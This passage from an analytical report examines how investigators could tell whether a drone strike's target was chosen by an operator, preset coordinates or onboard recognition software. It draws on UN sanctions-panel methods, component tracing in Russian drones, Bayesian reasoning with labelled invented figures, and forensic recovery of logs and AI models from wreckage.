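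The Panel checked flight FSQ1110, which the Kyrgyz airline FlySky operated on 24 September 2020, for signs of illicit cargo. The plane left Abu Dhabi at 23:45 and landed at 04:45 at Sidi Barani, a military air base in Egypt that the Panel had linked to Haftar's supply route. Its signal vanished from public tracking sites shortly after it entered Egyptian airspace. The cargo manifest listed only "Foodstuffs and Medicines". The air waybill gave a customs value of zero and named a different airline, Azee Air. Another form, stamped by Emirati officials, had the wrong date and gave the destination as Alexandria. The Panel counted 18 suspicious signs in all and concluded "beyond any reasonable doubt" that the plane had carried illicit cargo.

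The count of 18 overstates the evidence, since one careless clerk could account for several of the signs, and many small firms have poor websites. The strongest evidence is that the captain's flight log, which the Panel considered accurate, recorded the landing at Sidi Barani, while the form for officials listed Alexandria. Carelessness does not easily explain a false destination on a flight whose signal also disappeared.

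The Panel also tested innocent explanations. When it investigated Azee Air, the airline's lawyer argued that pilots could not switch the tracking signal on and off and that North Africa had few ground stations to receive it. The Panel consulted Kazakhstan's aviation authority and an independent technical source, and learned that crews could stop the signal and that satellites could now receive it where there were no ground stations. The Panel also recognised that after the Libyan ceasefire of 23 October 2020, an empty plane arriving to remove weapons would look much like one delivering them. That explanation did not apply to flight FSQ1110, which took place a month before the ceasefire.

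Several indicators together support a suspicion only if each is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. A false destination meets this condition. The outward signs of an autonomous engagement mostly do not, because terminal lock-on would produce them too. Collecting more of these signs would not help an investigator establish who or what selected the target.

A cargo flight also leaves records with others, such as aviation authorities, satellite companies and aircraft owners, who may have a missing document if the airline refuses to cooperate. But the only records of a drone's mode may be in the drone's memory and the files of the unit that launched it.

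### Unanswered letters

The Panel's published count of its correspondence shows how much it depended on cooperation. The figures below cover its mandate from February 2020 to February 2021.

| Recipient | Letters sent | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 11 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 9 |
| Russia | 9 | 4 |
| Libya | 26 | 6 |
| Kazakhstan | 8 | 8 |
| All states | 205 | 116 |
| Haftar's forces | 4 | 0 |
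| Companies | 116 | 62 |

Turkey's record had worsened. In the preceding few months it had answered four of eight letters. The totals also overstate how much states cooperated, because they count every reply, even those with no useful information. The United States took more than six months to respond about the captured Pantsir, and the Panel found no relevant information in its reply.

Neither of the Panel's two tables of company correspondence lists a letter to STM, the Kargu-2's manufacturer. The tables also omit Aselsan, Roketsan and Turkish Aerospace Industries, which made other Turkish systems that the Panel reported in Libya. The Panel did write to Turkey's procurement agency, the Presidency of Defence Industries, once in each period, but received no answer to either letter. The agency's head, Ismail Demir, later disputed the Panel's account of the drone. The tables do not give the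 subjects of letters, so it is unclear whether either one mentioned the Kargu-2.

The lack of a letter to STM is understandable in an embargo case, because the Panel held Turkey responsible for the delivery and a manufacturer's description of the software would not have changed that. But it is a serious gap in the evidence for a claim about how the drones were programmed. The Panel could have asked STM which versions it had exported, whether they could attack without an operator's confirmation, and whether they kept a log. STM might have refused to answer or lied, but a specific answer would have given later investigators something to check against a recovered drone.

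### Vetoes and empty chairs

A permanent member of the Council can also end a panel by vetoing its renewal. Russia did this in 2024 to the panel on North Korea, whose last full report had documented several Russian breaches of the sanctions, as Kenyon notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026). Eleven states now run their own monitoring team. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America, they published a report on North Korean workers abroad and urged the Council to restore the panel. Their team has no Council mandate, and a government that dislikes its conclusions can more easily dismiss them as the work of opponents.

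The Iran panel also lost its renewal vote on 17 September 2026. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports 11 votes for renewal, two against (Russia and China) and two abstentions. Russia argued that the resolution behind the sanctions had expired in October 2025. Western governments maintain that the sanctions were lawfully restored and still bind every state.

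The same dispute has hampered panels unrelated to Iran. Council members appoint the chairs of all the sanctions committees as a package, and they could not agree on whether the Iran committee still existed. The *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, which tracks the Council's work, reports that the Council's rotating presidents handled urgent business and held meetings between March and June on seven panels' reports, including those on Libya and Yemen. But committees could not hear from their experts between reports. By August the deadlock had lasted eight months, the longest in the Council's history according to the elected members' statement in Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

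Other panels are still working. The Council extended the group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo to August 2027, according to the United Nations' *Meetings Coverage*. In its 2026 report, the Libya panel again found continuous breaches of the embargo, and Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) lists Turkey among the five states responsible.

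No panel covers the war in Ukraine itself, because the Council has imposed no arms embargo on either side and Russia could veto one. UN experts could examine the missile in Kharkiv only because it came from North Korea. A drone built in Russia and launched at a Ukrainian city falls outside every panel's mandate.

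## What does an AI-capable computer in the wreckage prove?

No UN panel examines the drones that Russia launches at Ukraine, so Ukrainian military intelligence takes many of them apart, and a few independent organisations inspect them too. In August 2026 the intelligence service reported finding a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia, in a new Russian cruise missile. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026), Nvidia describes the module as designed for artificial intelligence, computer vision and robotics. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in a database of AI incidents, states that the module "strongly implies AI use in the weapon's operation".

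"AI use" can mean several things. An AI-capable computer found with a working camera proves that the weapon had the hardware to recognise targets, but not how anyone used that hardware.

### One computer, three jobs

A vision computer processes pictures from the camera many times a second and can use them for navigation, terminal lock-on or target selection. For navigation, which is useful where jamming blocks satellite signals, it compares the ground below with aerial images the crew loaded before launch, works out where the drone is and corrects the course. For terminal lock-on, it follows the part of the picture an operator has marked and steers to keep it in the centre. For target selection, it searches each picture for anything that matches a stored class, such as "truck", gives each match a confidence score, and steers towards one that scores high enough.

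All three jobs need a camera, a processor and a connection to the steering, so examiners can't tell which job the computer did just by finding these parts. The direction of the camera helps a little. A camera that points straight down suits navigation but is little use for diving on a truck. A forward-looking one could do any of the three jobs, or just give an operator a view.

Navigation is a common reason to fit an AI-capable computer to a drone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI-enabled navigation often reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. That reduction could justify fitting the computer even if the computer never recognised a target. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* lists navigation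 by preloaded images as one possible use of the V2U's camera and Jetson computer.

Similar computers turn up in very different aircraft. Ukrainian intelligence found an older Jetson in a Russian attack drone called the Klin, and noted similar equipment in several other types, including Zala drones, which are mostly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI-enabled "Klin" drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules* describes the Klin's system as "automatic target acquisition", which could mean either locking on to a marked vehicle or finding one unaided. Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* is similarly ambiguous when it says the Jetson in the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, enables it to "autonomously seek and track specific objects". A drone with only terminal lock-on can track a target, but seeking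 might amount to selecting one.

Two Ukrainian specialists have drawn different conclusions from similar wreckage. The radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov published photographs of a modified Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that normally flies to fixed coordinates. According to UAS Vision's *Russia's New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*, the drone had a camera and a vision module, but also a radio modem through which an operator could fly it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian major general Klochkov describes a similar Shahed as identifying targets by itself. Both may be right about what the drones could do, but neither description establishes who or what chose the target on a particular flight.

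### Signs of an operator

A radio and a control antenna suggest that somebody could send commands to the drone. But the radio may only have sent back video or position reports, and an operator with a working link may still have let the software choose the target.

Examiners also have to work out what an antenna is for. Ukrainian intelligence found a Kometa, which protects satellite navigation against jamming, in a Shahed armed with anti-aircraft missiles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026). A Kometa antenna receives signals from satellites, not from an operator. An examiner who mistook one for a control antenna might conclude that a person had piloted a drone that flew without a pilot.

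A fibre-optic spool is better evidence of a pilot. The drone unwinds a cable as it flies, which carries video to the operator and commands back, safe from jamming. The Moscow Times' *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (2026) reports that the canister can weigh up to 5 kilograms, which reduces the explosive a drone can carry. Few crews would fit one to a drone they didn't plan to control. The cable's length also limits how far away the operator can have been. Fenix Insight's *Fibre-Optic Guided One-way Attack Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle* (2025) records a Russian drone with a 10.8-kilometre reel. The cable may also lead back towards the launch position. Even so, software may have finished the attack after the cable snapped, or picked the target while the operator watched.

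A mobile modem also suggests remote piloting, but over an ordinary phone network. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* describes a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card in the V2U, which an operator could use to fly the drone by video. A crew might equally use a modem only to receive pictures or track the drone's position.

Wreckage with no sign of a control link is harder to interpret. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a Russian Molniya drone that struck a Ukrainian facility had a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said this pointed to navigation and targeting without a human operator. If the drone had no link, nobody was steering it at the end. But someone could have entered the facility's coordinates before launch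 and left the computer to navigate by landmarks, which would have worked well because a facility does not move. The antenna may also have burned, broken off or been inside the airframe.

### Navigation units, warheads and fuzes

A drone needs a satellite-navigation receiver to fly to fixed coordinates, but operators also use satellite navigation to reach an area, and a drone that searches the area by itself might too. The same is true of inertial units, which measure acceleration and rotation. The one in the missile-carrying Shahed was a Japanese part that Murata, its maker, introduced in late 2024 for self-driving cars and driver assistance. It is only a motion sensor, but someone who read "autonomous driving" in the product description might mistake it for evidence of an autonomous weapon.

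A warhead gives some idea of what the people who armed the drone expected to hit. A shaped charge, which concentrates its blast to pierce armour, suggests a vehicle, while a fragmentation warhead suggests people or light equipment. But crews also use whatever they have. Nicholls (2025), in *North Korean submunition found in drone used to attack Ukraine, report finds*, describes a small bomb, made in 2000 for rocket artillery, that Ukrainian authorities recovered after an attack on Kherson. Somebody had fixed it to a video-piloted drone with a wooden stick, wire and duct tape. The bomb's original purpose doesn't show how the drone was aimed. An analyst's note on another improvised weapon in the Open Source Munitions Portal, an online archive of weapon images, says that the drone turns the munition into a guided missile, regardless of how it was designed to be delivered.

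Fuzes are even less informative. A point-detonating fuze sets off the warhead when the nose hits something, no matter who or what aimed the weapon. A fuze that needs a command from the operator would be evidence that the weapon had a link to the operator, but the operator might have used that link only to arm the warhead.

### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule is a way to combine uncertain clues. An investigator lists the possible explanations and gives each a starting probability, called the prior. For each clue, the investigator estimates how often it would turn up if each explanation were true, which is called the likelihood. The investigator then multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gives the new probabilities.

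Suppose a drone has hit a parked army truck. An operator may have selected the truck on a screen, with or without terminal lock-on, someone may have entered a fixed point before launch, or the drone may have selected the truck on its own. All numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the likelihood of the clue, then the updated probability.

| Clue | Operator selects | Fixed point | Machine selects |
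|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any examination | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Examiners find a vision computer | 0.4, giving 49% | 0.5, giving 31% | 1.0, giving 20% |
| They find no control antenna or fibre | 0.02, giving 2% | 0.8, giving 56% | 0.9, giving 42% |
| They find software that lists target classes and is linked to the steering | 0.3, giving 1% | 0.1, giving 12% | 0.95, giving 86% |

For the first clue, the calculations are 60 × 0.4 = 24, 30 × 0.5 = 15 and 10 × 1.0 = 10, which add up to 49. Finding the computer therefore raises the chance of machine selection from 10 per cent to 10 in 49, or about 20 per cent. This is still the least likely explanation, because many drones of the other two kinds would carry the same computer for lock-on or navigation.

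The second clue almost rules out the operator, who needs a link at least until marking the target. The 0.02 allows for a link that the examiners missed. The clue barely separates the other two explanations, because a drone flying to a fixed point has nearly as little use for an antenna as one that selects its own target. The chance of machine selection rises from 20 to 42 per cent mainly because the operator explanation loses probability to the other two, and the fixed point gains more of it.

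An investigator who forgot about fixed points and considered only the operator and the machine would go badly wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, the first two clues would put the probability of machine selection at 95 per cent. Treating a missing antenna as proof of autonomous targeting risks this error.

The third clue is the only one that strongly favours machine selection over a fixed point, by 9.5 to 1. It is weaker evidence against an operator having chosen the target, because lock-on software may also recognise classes of vehicle and steer the drone. Examiners also have to read the computer's memory to find this clue, since inspecting the parts won't reveal it. Even with all three clues, there is still about a one in seven chance that a person chose the target.

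### How far to trust the 86 per cent

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent under each explanation, so finding one does not change the chance of finding another. This is doubtful for real drones, because a manufacturer might load the same software onto every vision computer it installs, including those used only for navigation. If 60 per cent of fixed-point drones with such a computer had the recognition software, instead of 10 per cent, the final chance would be 54 per cent for machine selection and 45 per cent for a fixed point.

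The software can't be independent of the computer it runs on, so the likelihoods in the last row have to describe drones that already have a vision computer. An investigator who instead used the share of all operator-flown drones that carry the software would count the rarity of the computer twice and make the operator look less likely than the evidence justified.

The result also depends on the condition of the wreckage. If fire had destroyed so much that examiners would miss the link on 30 per cent of operator-flown drones, the operator's figure would rise from 0.02 to 0.3. With the other numbers unchanged, the result would be 18 per cent for the operator, 10 per cent for the fixed point and 72 per cent for the machine. Examiners should therefore record which sections of the drone they recovered as well as which parts they failed to find.

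The priors have the largest effect. If the investigator had started with a 1 per cent chance of machine selection, and kept the operator twice as likely as the fixed point, the same three clues would have raised that chance to only 37 per cent. Starting at 30 per cent would have raised it to 96 per cent. Two people who disagree about how widely Russia uses autonomous drones can therefore examine the same wreckage, reason correctly and reach different conclusions. To set the prior well, an investigator would need to know how often the launching unit used each mode, and armies keep that information secret.

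### Counting and tracing parts

An investigator might hope to replace some of the invented likelihoods with counts from real drones. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a UK-based organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has done a lot of this counting. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) covers CAR's results from Ukraine in its first half. It reports that CAR's teams had inspected hundreds of advanced weapons and documented more than 12,000 components since February 2022.

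Conflict Armament Research (CAR) teams photograph each weapon and its parts, copy the markings and enter them in a database called iTrace. They record the date and location and interview the forces that hold the weapon, as CAR's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025) explains. CAR does not base investigations on pictures from social media, because their origin is hard to verify and they often do not show the markings. Like the UN panels, CAR asks a part's manufacturer who bought it, then traces the part from buyer to buyer. By April 2025 it had sent manufacturers more than 1,500 such requests about weapons in Ukraine.

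In 20 Shaheds and Russian copies, CAR documented nearly 2,000 components and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 came from companies based in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran. One Shahed that came down in April 2023 contained a voltage converter made between 9 and 15 January that year, so somebody assembled the drone and sent it to the front within about three months.

Tracing can also link weapons used in different wars. CAR found a Japanese part in a Shahed in Ukraine and contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed that the part was the same model as one UN experts had seen in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The parts came from a single batch sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. Tracing is often harder than this because many components have no individual serial number, some are counterfeit, and the brand on a chip may belong to a company that designed the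 chip but did not make it.

The brand may not reveal who supplied the weapon either. *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), covers more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. The Jerusalem Post quotes CAR as linking only 5 per cent of the components in one June 2025 seizure to Iranian production. The labels pointed more clearly to Iran as the source because they used Iranian names for the missiles, such as "358" for one that the Houthis call "Saqr".

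None of this supplies the likelihoods for the table. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) could count how many drones of a given model carried a vision computer, but it would also have to know which of them had selected their own targets, and it did not try to find out. Its 13 dispatches on Ukraine, published between May 2022 and February 2024, cover matters such as who made an engine, where a drone came from and when a missile left the factory. CAR's sample also isn't random, because its teams see only part of what Ukraine recovers and the Ukrainian authorities control their access.

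CAR is careful about what it infers from debris. It documented two weapons with airframes based on the Kh-55, a Russian cruise missile reportedly also used as a decoy, but said it could not tell from the remains whether they had carried full explosive payloads. It also found no direct evidence for a popular claim that Russia was taking chips from dishwashers and refrigerators to build missiles. The missiles contained many ordinary commercial components, but Russia could have bought those without dismantling appliances.

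Other examiners also use a weapon's maker to infer who used it. Ball, in *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan*, an analysis for the consultancy Armament Research Services, examined images of an unfamiliar drone that had come down in Iran in March 2026. Ball matched its engine, warhead and small stickers to a model seen in Sudan, and concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that a state-owned company in the United Arab Emirates had made both. Ball could not use serial numbers from the drones in Sudan because someone had removed them. Ball also judged that the Emirates had likely taken part in attacks on Iran. This conclusion is weaker, because a Sudanese paramilitary force used the related drones in Sudan, so an Emirati drone need not have an Emirati crew. The Wall Street Journal's separate report of Emirati air strikes on Iran does give it some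 support from outside the wreckage.

CAR did once judge how someone intended to use a part. In November 2024 its investigators examined gas cylinders from a ship bound for a Houthi-controlled port in Yemen. The cylinders had "oxygen" labels, but CAR concluded that the Houthis intended to fill them with hydrogen to power drones. It considered whether they were instead for civilian use or for a missile's gas system, like a similar tank found in the debris of a missile launched at Dubai's airport. It acknowledged that the shipment lacked the fuel-cell stacks that turn hydrogen into electricity. CAR based its conclusion mainly on the manufacturers' paperwork packed with the cylinders, which described them as parts of a drone fuel system. A vision computer in a crashed drone rarely comes with paperwork, so the best evidence of what it was for is usually whatever remains in its memory.

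## What can be read from a recovered drone's electronics?

An examiner who can read a drone's memory may learn which programs it carried, how they were configured and what happened in the last seconds of the flight. But examiners have developed most of their methods on shop-bought drones. *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (2026) notes that most drone forensics research was done in controlled settings or focused on tools, and little of it studied how people investigate real incidents.

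The most practical guide is *Best Practices for Drone Forensics*, from SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence. The 2024 version still covers only consumer drones.

### From the crash site to a checked copy

Once explosives specialists have made the drone safe, the examiner records its position, damage and serial numbers, and whether it still has power. SWGDE also advises collecting any controllers, phones and tablets nearby, because they may hold copies of the flight data, but in a war these devices are usually on the other side of the front.

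The examiner then puts the drone in a container that blocks radio signals, or removes the battery, in case someone tries to erase the memory remotely. Switching the drone on to see whether it works could destroy the record of the attack, because some popular models start a new log whenever they have power and delete old logs when storage runs short.

The examiner then images the storage, which means copying every bit of it, including areas the drone's software treats as empty. A memory card is easy to remove and copy. Plugging in a USB cable rarely gives a full copy of a chip soldered to the circuit board, so the examiner clips contacts onto the chip or removes it and reads it in an adapter. If the chip is physically damaged, the examiner may have to repair broken connections or work out what each contact does.

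The raw copy is one long string of data. Recovery software uses the storage's directory to divide it into files. If the directory is damaged, the software looks for patterns that mark the start of known file types. Deleted files often remain until new data overwrites them.

The examiner also computes a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the copy. The physicist Jürgen Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that changing a single bit of the data produces a different hash, and that nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. Two laboratories that get the same hash therefore know that their copies are identical. But a hash can't show that the data were genuine to begin with, because a soldier could have changed a setting before anyone made the first copy.

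A matching hash doesn't prove that a copy contains anything useful. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho, 2026) describes attempts to copy the memory chips of three cheap drones by clipping contacts onto them. On two of the drones, the better type of clip gave a complete copy in about three out of four attempts, and all complete copies from the same drone had the same hash. On the third, the reading program repeatedly reported success, but the hashes differed, and the copy the team kept for analysis was almost entirely blank.

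More and colleagues found this by measuring how varied the data were and searching for traces of an operating system. An investigator who skipped these checks might report that someone had erased the memory, when the cause could have been a poor contact.

### How much examiners recover

The most detailed recovery rates come from *An integrated decision-tree framework for UAV forensic data recovery* (March 2026), by Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov. They tested 43 storage devices of the kinds that drones use. Twenty-three had physical damage, and the other 20 had faults such as deleted files or a corrupted directory.

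| Problem | Device or method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | microSD card | 95% |
| Physical damage | Memory chip soldered to the board (eMMC) | 85% |
| Physical damage | Memory and controller sealed in one block | 70%, or 90% after tracing the contacts |
| Corrupted files | Repairing the directory | 72% of files, with 81% of the data complete |
| Corrupted files | Searching for file patterns | 88% of files, with 63% complete |
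| Corrupted files | Combining the two | 94% of files, with 89% complete |
| Corrupted files | An expert working partly by hand | 97% of files, with 92% complete |

The paper's headline success rate is 92.3 per cent for physically damaged devices without encryption. No whole number of successes out of 23 gives that percentage. The figure may refer to a smaller group, since 12 out of 13 would fit, or to something other than a count of devices.

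The paper also reports that recovery fell from 90 per cent below 130 °C to under 5 per cent above 142 °C. This is hard to reconcile with its description of heating chips to between 200 and 480 °C, so an investigator shouldn't discard a chip only because it was in a hotter fire.

These results come from a laboratory, where conditions are less harsh than a warhead exploding beside the memory. Baibussinov and colleagues estimate that dust or damp in the field could raise the failure rate for physical recovery by 15 to 20 per cent. They did not test the proprietary formats that military autopilots use.

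Investigators may also recover most of the data but miss the one entry that matters. The team reconstructed flight records with 89 per cent "temporal consistency", which may be enough to map a route. But determining who chose a target can depend on the order of two entries a second apart. Parmar and Chaudhary argue in *A Confidence Aware Multi Layer Framework* that drone forensics has paid too little attention to this kind of uncertainty.

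Recovering a file is also easier than understanding it. *Digital Forensic Analysis of UAV Flight Data Using Static and Dynamic Methods* describes a test on a drone from a coal-mining area. Examiners recovered dozens of photographs and videos, some of them deleted, but could not identify three log files. Decoding tools already exist for some consumer drones. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) describes how researchers decoded the flight records of the DJI Phantom III and published a free program to read them. Examiners of military drones rarely have such help. They may also face encryption and self-destruct functions, according to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025).

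Baibussinov and colleagues call proprietary encryption an "insurmountable barrier". An examiner with a perfect copy of the encrypted storage may still be unable to read any of it.

Some evidence disappears even without encryption or damage. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from AI systems by how quickly it vanishes. The contents of a processor's working memory go first. Logs last longer, if the system kept any, and the trained model is among the most durable items. An investigator may therefore recover the recognition model from a storage chip, but details held in working memory, such as which object the software was following and whether it was waiting for an operator, are lost when the power fails.

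The best-preserved drones are often those that failed to explode. They can't show what happened in a successful attack, but they may show how the unit that launched them set up other drones of the same model. That evidence would help an investigator choose the starting probability in a calculation like the one in the previous section.

### What each kind of file can prove

SWGDE reports that consumer drones commonly contain flight logs, planned routes, launch locations, configuration files, video and records of paired devices. A drone with a vision computer might also contain terrain images, a recognition model and a record of the operator's commands.

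| Item | What it can show | Findings it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and paired devices | Which drone it is and which controller it used | Weapon identity; who launched it |
| Flight log | Launch point, route, loss of link and start of the dive | Who launched it; some evidence of mode |
| Mission file | Coordinates, search area and limits that the crew entered | Who or what selected the target; instructions |
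| Terrain images | Preparation for navigating by camera | Installed software |
| Recognition model and list of target classes | The kinds of object the software could pick out | Capability; installed software |
| Settings | Whether the software had to wait for a person | Mode in use |
| Stored video | What the camera saw, and perhaps a marker on the target | Who or what selected the target |
| Operator commands | What a person ordered, and when | Mode in use; who or what selected the target |

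A mission file can be strong evidence that a person chose the target. If it contains a single attack point three metres from the crater, somebody almost certainly entered the target before launch. A search area several kilometres wide would suggest that the crew did not know exactly what the drone would hit, although an operator could still have chosen the target during the flight. The examiner should compare the positions in the log with the place where the drone came down, because a satellite receiver that was not properly calibrated at start-up can record false positions.

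The recognition model is a neural network, and its class list gives the kinds of object the weapon could attack if its software had permission to do so. People are likely to overrate the model as evidence of who chose the target, because the model and its list would be the same whether the software chose it, an operator chose it or the drone never took off.

The list of classes may not even show what the drone's makers wanted to attack. The standard version of YOLO, a widely used family of free recognition models, has 80 classes, including people, trucks, toasters and toothbrushes, so finding "person" on the list is little evidence that the makers wanted to attack people. A short list of military vehicles is much better evidence that somebody trained the model for use in a weapon.

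### Reading the last minute of a log

A log is more useful because it records events in order. For example, *Onboard Message Log Messages* describes what a log from ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, may contain, including uploaded mission commands, positions from satellite navigation and emergency responses to a lost radio or ground-station link. Each entry includes the time since start-up, in millionths of a second. A user can pause the logging of continuous sensor readings, but the program still logs events and mode changes, according to ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner*.

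An examiner can't tell from a drone's flight mode whether a human approved the attack or chose the target. In some autopilots, "auto" may mean following a route without a pilot. The recognition software often runs on a separate computer, which may or may not keep its own log.

The two invented logs below describe attacks on a truck by drones of the same model. Times are in minutes and seconds since start-up.

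| Time | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| 31:02 | Attack mode: automatic | Attack mode: operator must confirm |
| 31:40 | | Object 17 detected: truck, confidence 0.78 |
| 31:46 | | Operator command: confirm object 17 |
| 31:52 | Control link lost | Control link lost |
| 31:58 | | Object 17 lost from view |
| 32:05 | Object 17 detected: truck, confidence 0.84 | Object 17 detected: truck, confidence 0.84 |
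| 32:06 | Target set: object 17, source: software | Target kept: object 17, source: operator |
| 32:07 | Dive begins | Dive begins |

In Log B, the operator confirmed the truck six seconds before the link failed. The software then found the truck again and finished the attack, which makes this a case of terminal lock-on. The lost link, the detection at 32:05 and the dive look like autonomous selection, and someone who saw only those events could not tell the two attacks apart.

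The entry at 32:06 in Log A is the deciding evidence that the software selected the target, because it lists the software as the target's source. The mode entry supports this conclusion but would not be enough alone. If Log A also contained an operator's confirmation at 31:46, a person would have selected the target, even though the software was permitted to select one.

Log B still leaves some doubt about whether the operator chose the target, because the software stopped detecting the truck for seven seconds. "Object 17" is only a label assigned by the software. If two similar trucks were on the road, the software may have given that label to the wrong one after the gap, and so mistakenly targeted a truck the operator hadn't chosen. Stored video might reveal such an error.

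The lack of an operator's command in Log A is significant only if the log is complete. ArduPilot counts the entries it fails to write, so an examiner can check for gaps. It also holds entries in a temporary buffer before writing them to storage, so the latest ones may be lost if the power fails on impact. These could include the choice of target, if it was made when the drone was already close.

Separate computers also have separate clocks. Suppose the recognition computer started eight seconds after the autopilot, and each counts time from its own start-up. If the recognition computer set a target four seconds after the operator's command, the target would appear to have been set four seconds before the command, and the examiner might conclude that the software had chosen first. To correct this, the examiner needs an event that both computers recorded, such as the start of the dive.

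Despite these problems, a complete, time-stamped record of mode changes and commands would be the strongest evidence an examiner could find in a drone. The other files mostly show what the drone could do or what somebody planned, while this record can show the choice itself. Altmann proposes that armies keep a fuller record. It would include what the operator saw, video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands from just before target selection until shortly after the order to attack, with the names of the operator and commander.

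Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself in the attack should send its record to the control station beforehand. That would have worked for the operator's confirmation in Log B. In Log A, though, the software chose the target after the link had failed, so the drone could not have sent the entry recording that choice. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that military models should keep records that let investigators trace actions back to the inputs behind them. On an expendable drone, such a record would have to survive the explosion.

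### Recovering a model that still works

If there is no useful log, an examiner can still try to recover the recognition software and test it. The examiner needs both the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the code that uses them, which developers often modify.

*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Zen that recovers AI models from a snapshot of a computer's working memory. Its worked example is a drone with a customised recognition model. Zen extracted the model's 9.3 million weights, identified YOLOv5 as the model its developers had started from, and found the code they had added or changed. It then used these changes to rebuild a working copy. On a standard test of finding and labelling objects, where 1 is a perfect score, the copy scored 0.413, the same as the original.

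Zen rebuilt all 21 models in the study, including language models. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, which recovered 30 out of 30 models.

The examiner has to run the rebuilt model on pictures to learn what it recognises. Identifying the original model doesn't reveal what the drone was set up to find, because Zen's matching method doesn't use the values of the weights. It would trace a model trained to find cars and one trained to find tanks to the same source.

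These perfect results also came from an undamaged workstation that was running the model when the team copied its memory. A wrecked drone has lost the contents of its working memory. If the storage survives and the examiner can read it, they could load the software onto an identical computer, run it there and copy that computer's memory. Starting the drone's own computer before copying the storage could overwrite the logs.

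Other methods apply to devices more like the small computers in drones. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran the compiled programs that such devices use and reconstructed the neural networks in them by observing the programs' behaviour. This worked even with a proprietary program from a closed-source compiler.

*DeepFreeze* (2021) describes using a cold boot attack to recover a model from a commercial device with little loss of accuracy. The attack relies on memory chips keeping their contents for a short time after losing power, especially when cold. It might work on a captured drone that is still running, but not on wreckage collected the next morning.

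### Replaying the attack on a bench

In a bench replay, the examiner runs the recovered software on the same type of computer and feeds it recorded images instead of live camera video. The best images are the drone's own video from the last minute of its flight. The examiner gives no operator commands and checks whether the software detects a target, what confidence score it gives, and whether it issues steering commands.

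Investigators with a readable module, as in the Zaporizhzhia case, could in principle test whether the software steers towards a truck without any command or waits for confirmation. This would show whether the drone could select a target by itself with the settings tested or required a person. They could establish the mode used in the attack only if they had the settings from that moment.

A replay is less useful for establishing who selected the target. If the drone hit an army truck and the software picks out the truck in a replay, either the software or an operator could have chosen it, since both would look for army trucks. A failure to match can be more informative. If the drone hit a roadside kiosk and the software never picks out the kiosk in repeated replays of the drone's own video, machine selection is much less likely, and the investigator should look harder for evidence of an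 operator or a set of coordinates.

But a replay may not reproduce what the software did in flight. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the result can depend on the model version, the settings, how the system prepares its inputs and randomness in the software. Small differences matter most when the software's confidence is close to the level at which the drone attacks.

Suppose the software acts only on objects that score at least 0.60, and it scored a truck at 0.61 in flight. Stored video is usually compressed and may lack detail that the live picture had, so a replay might score the same truck at 0.58. The software would then seem to have ignored a truck that it actually attacked. The examiner should therefore run the test many times, with slightly altered copies of the video, and report the range of results.

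Recorded video also shows the original flight path whatever steering commands the software gives, whereas in a real attack each turn changes what the camera sees next. The test is therefore most reliable up to the moment the software first picks a target. Testing what follows requires a simulator, and the software may react differently to artificial images.

If the attacking drone's memory did not survive, an examiner may have to use software from another drone of the same model. The replay would show what that second drone could do. A software update or a different mission file could have made the attacking drone behave differently, even if the same factory built both drones and the same unit launched them.

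## How far can a warring party's analysis of captured drones be trusted?

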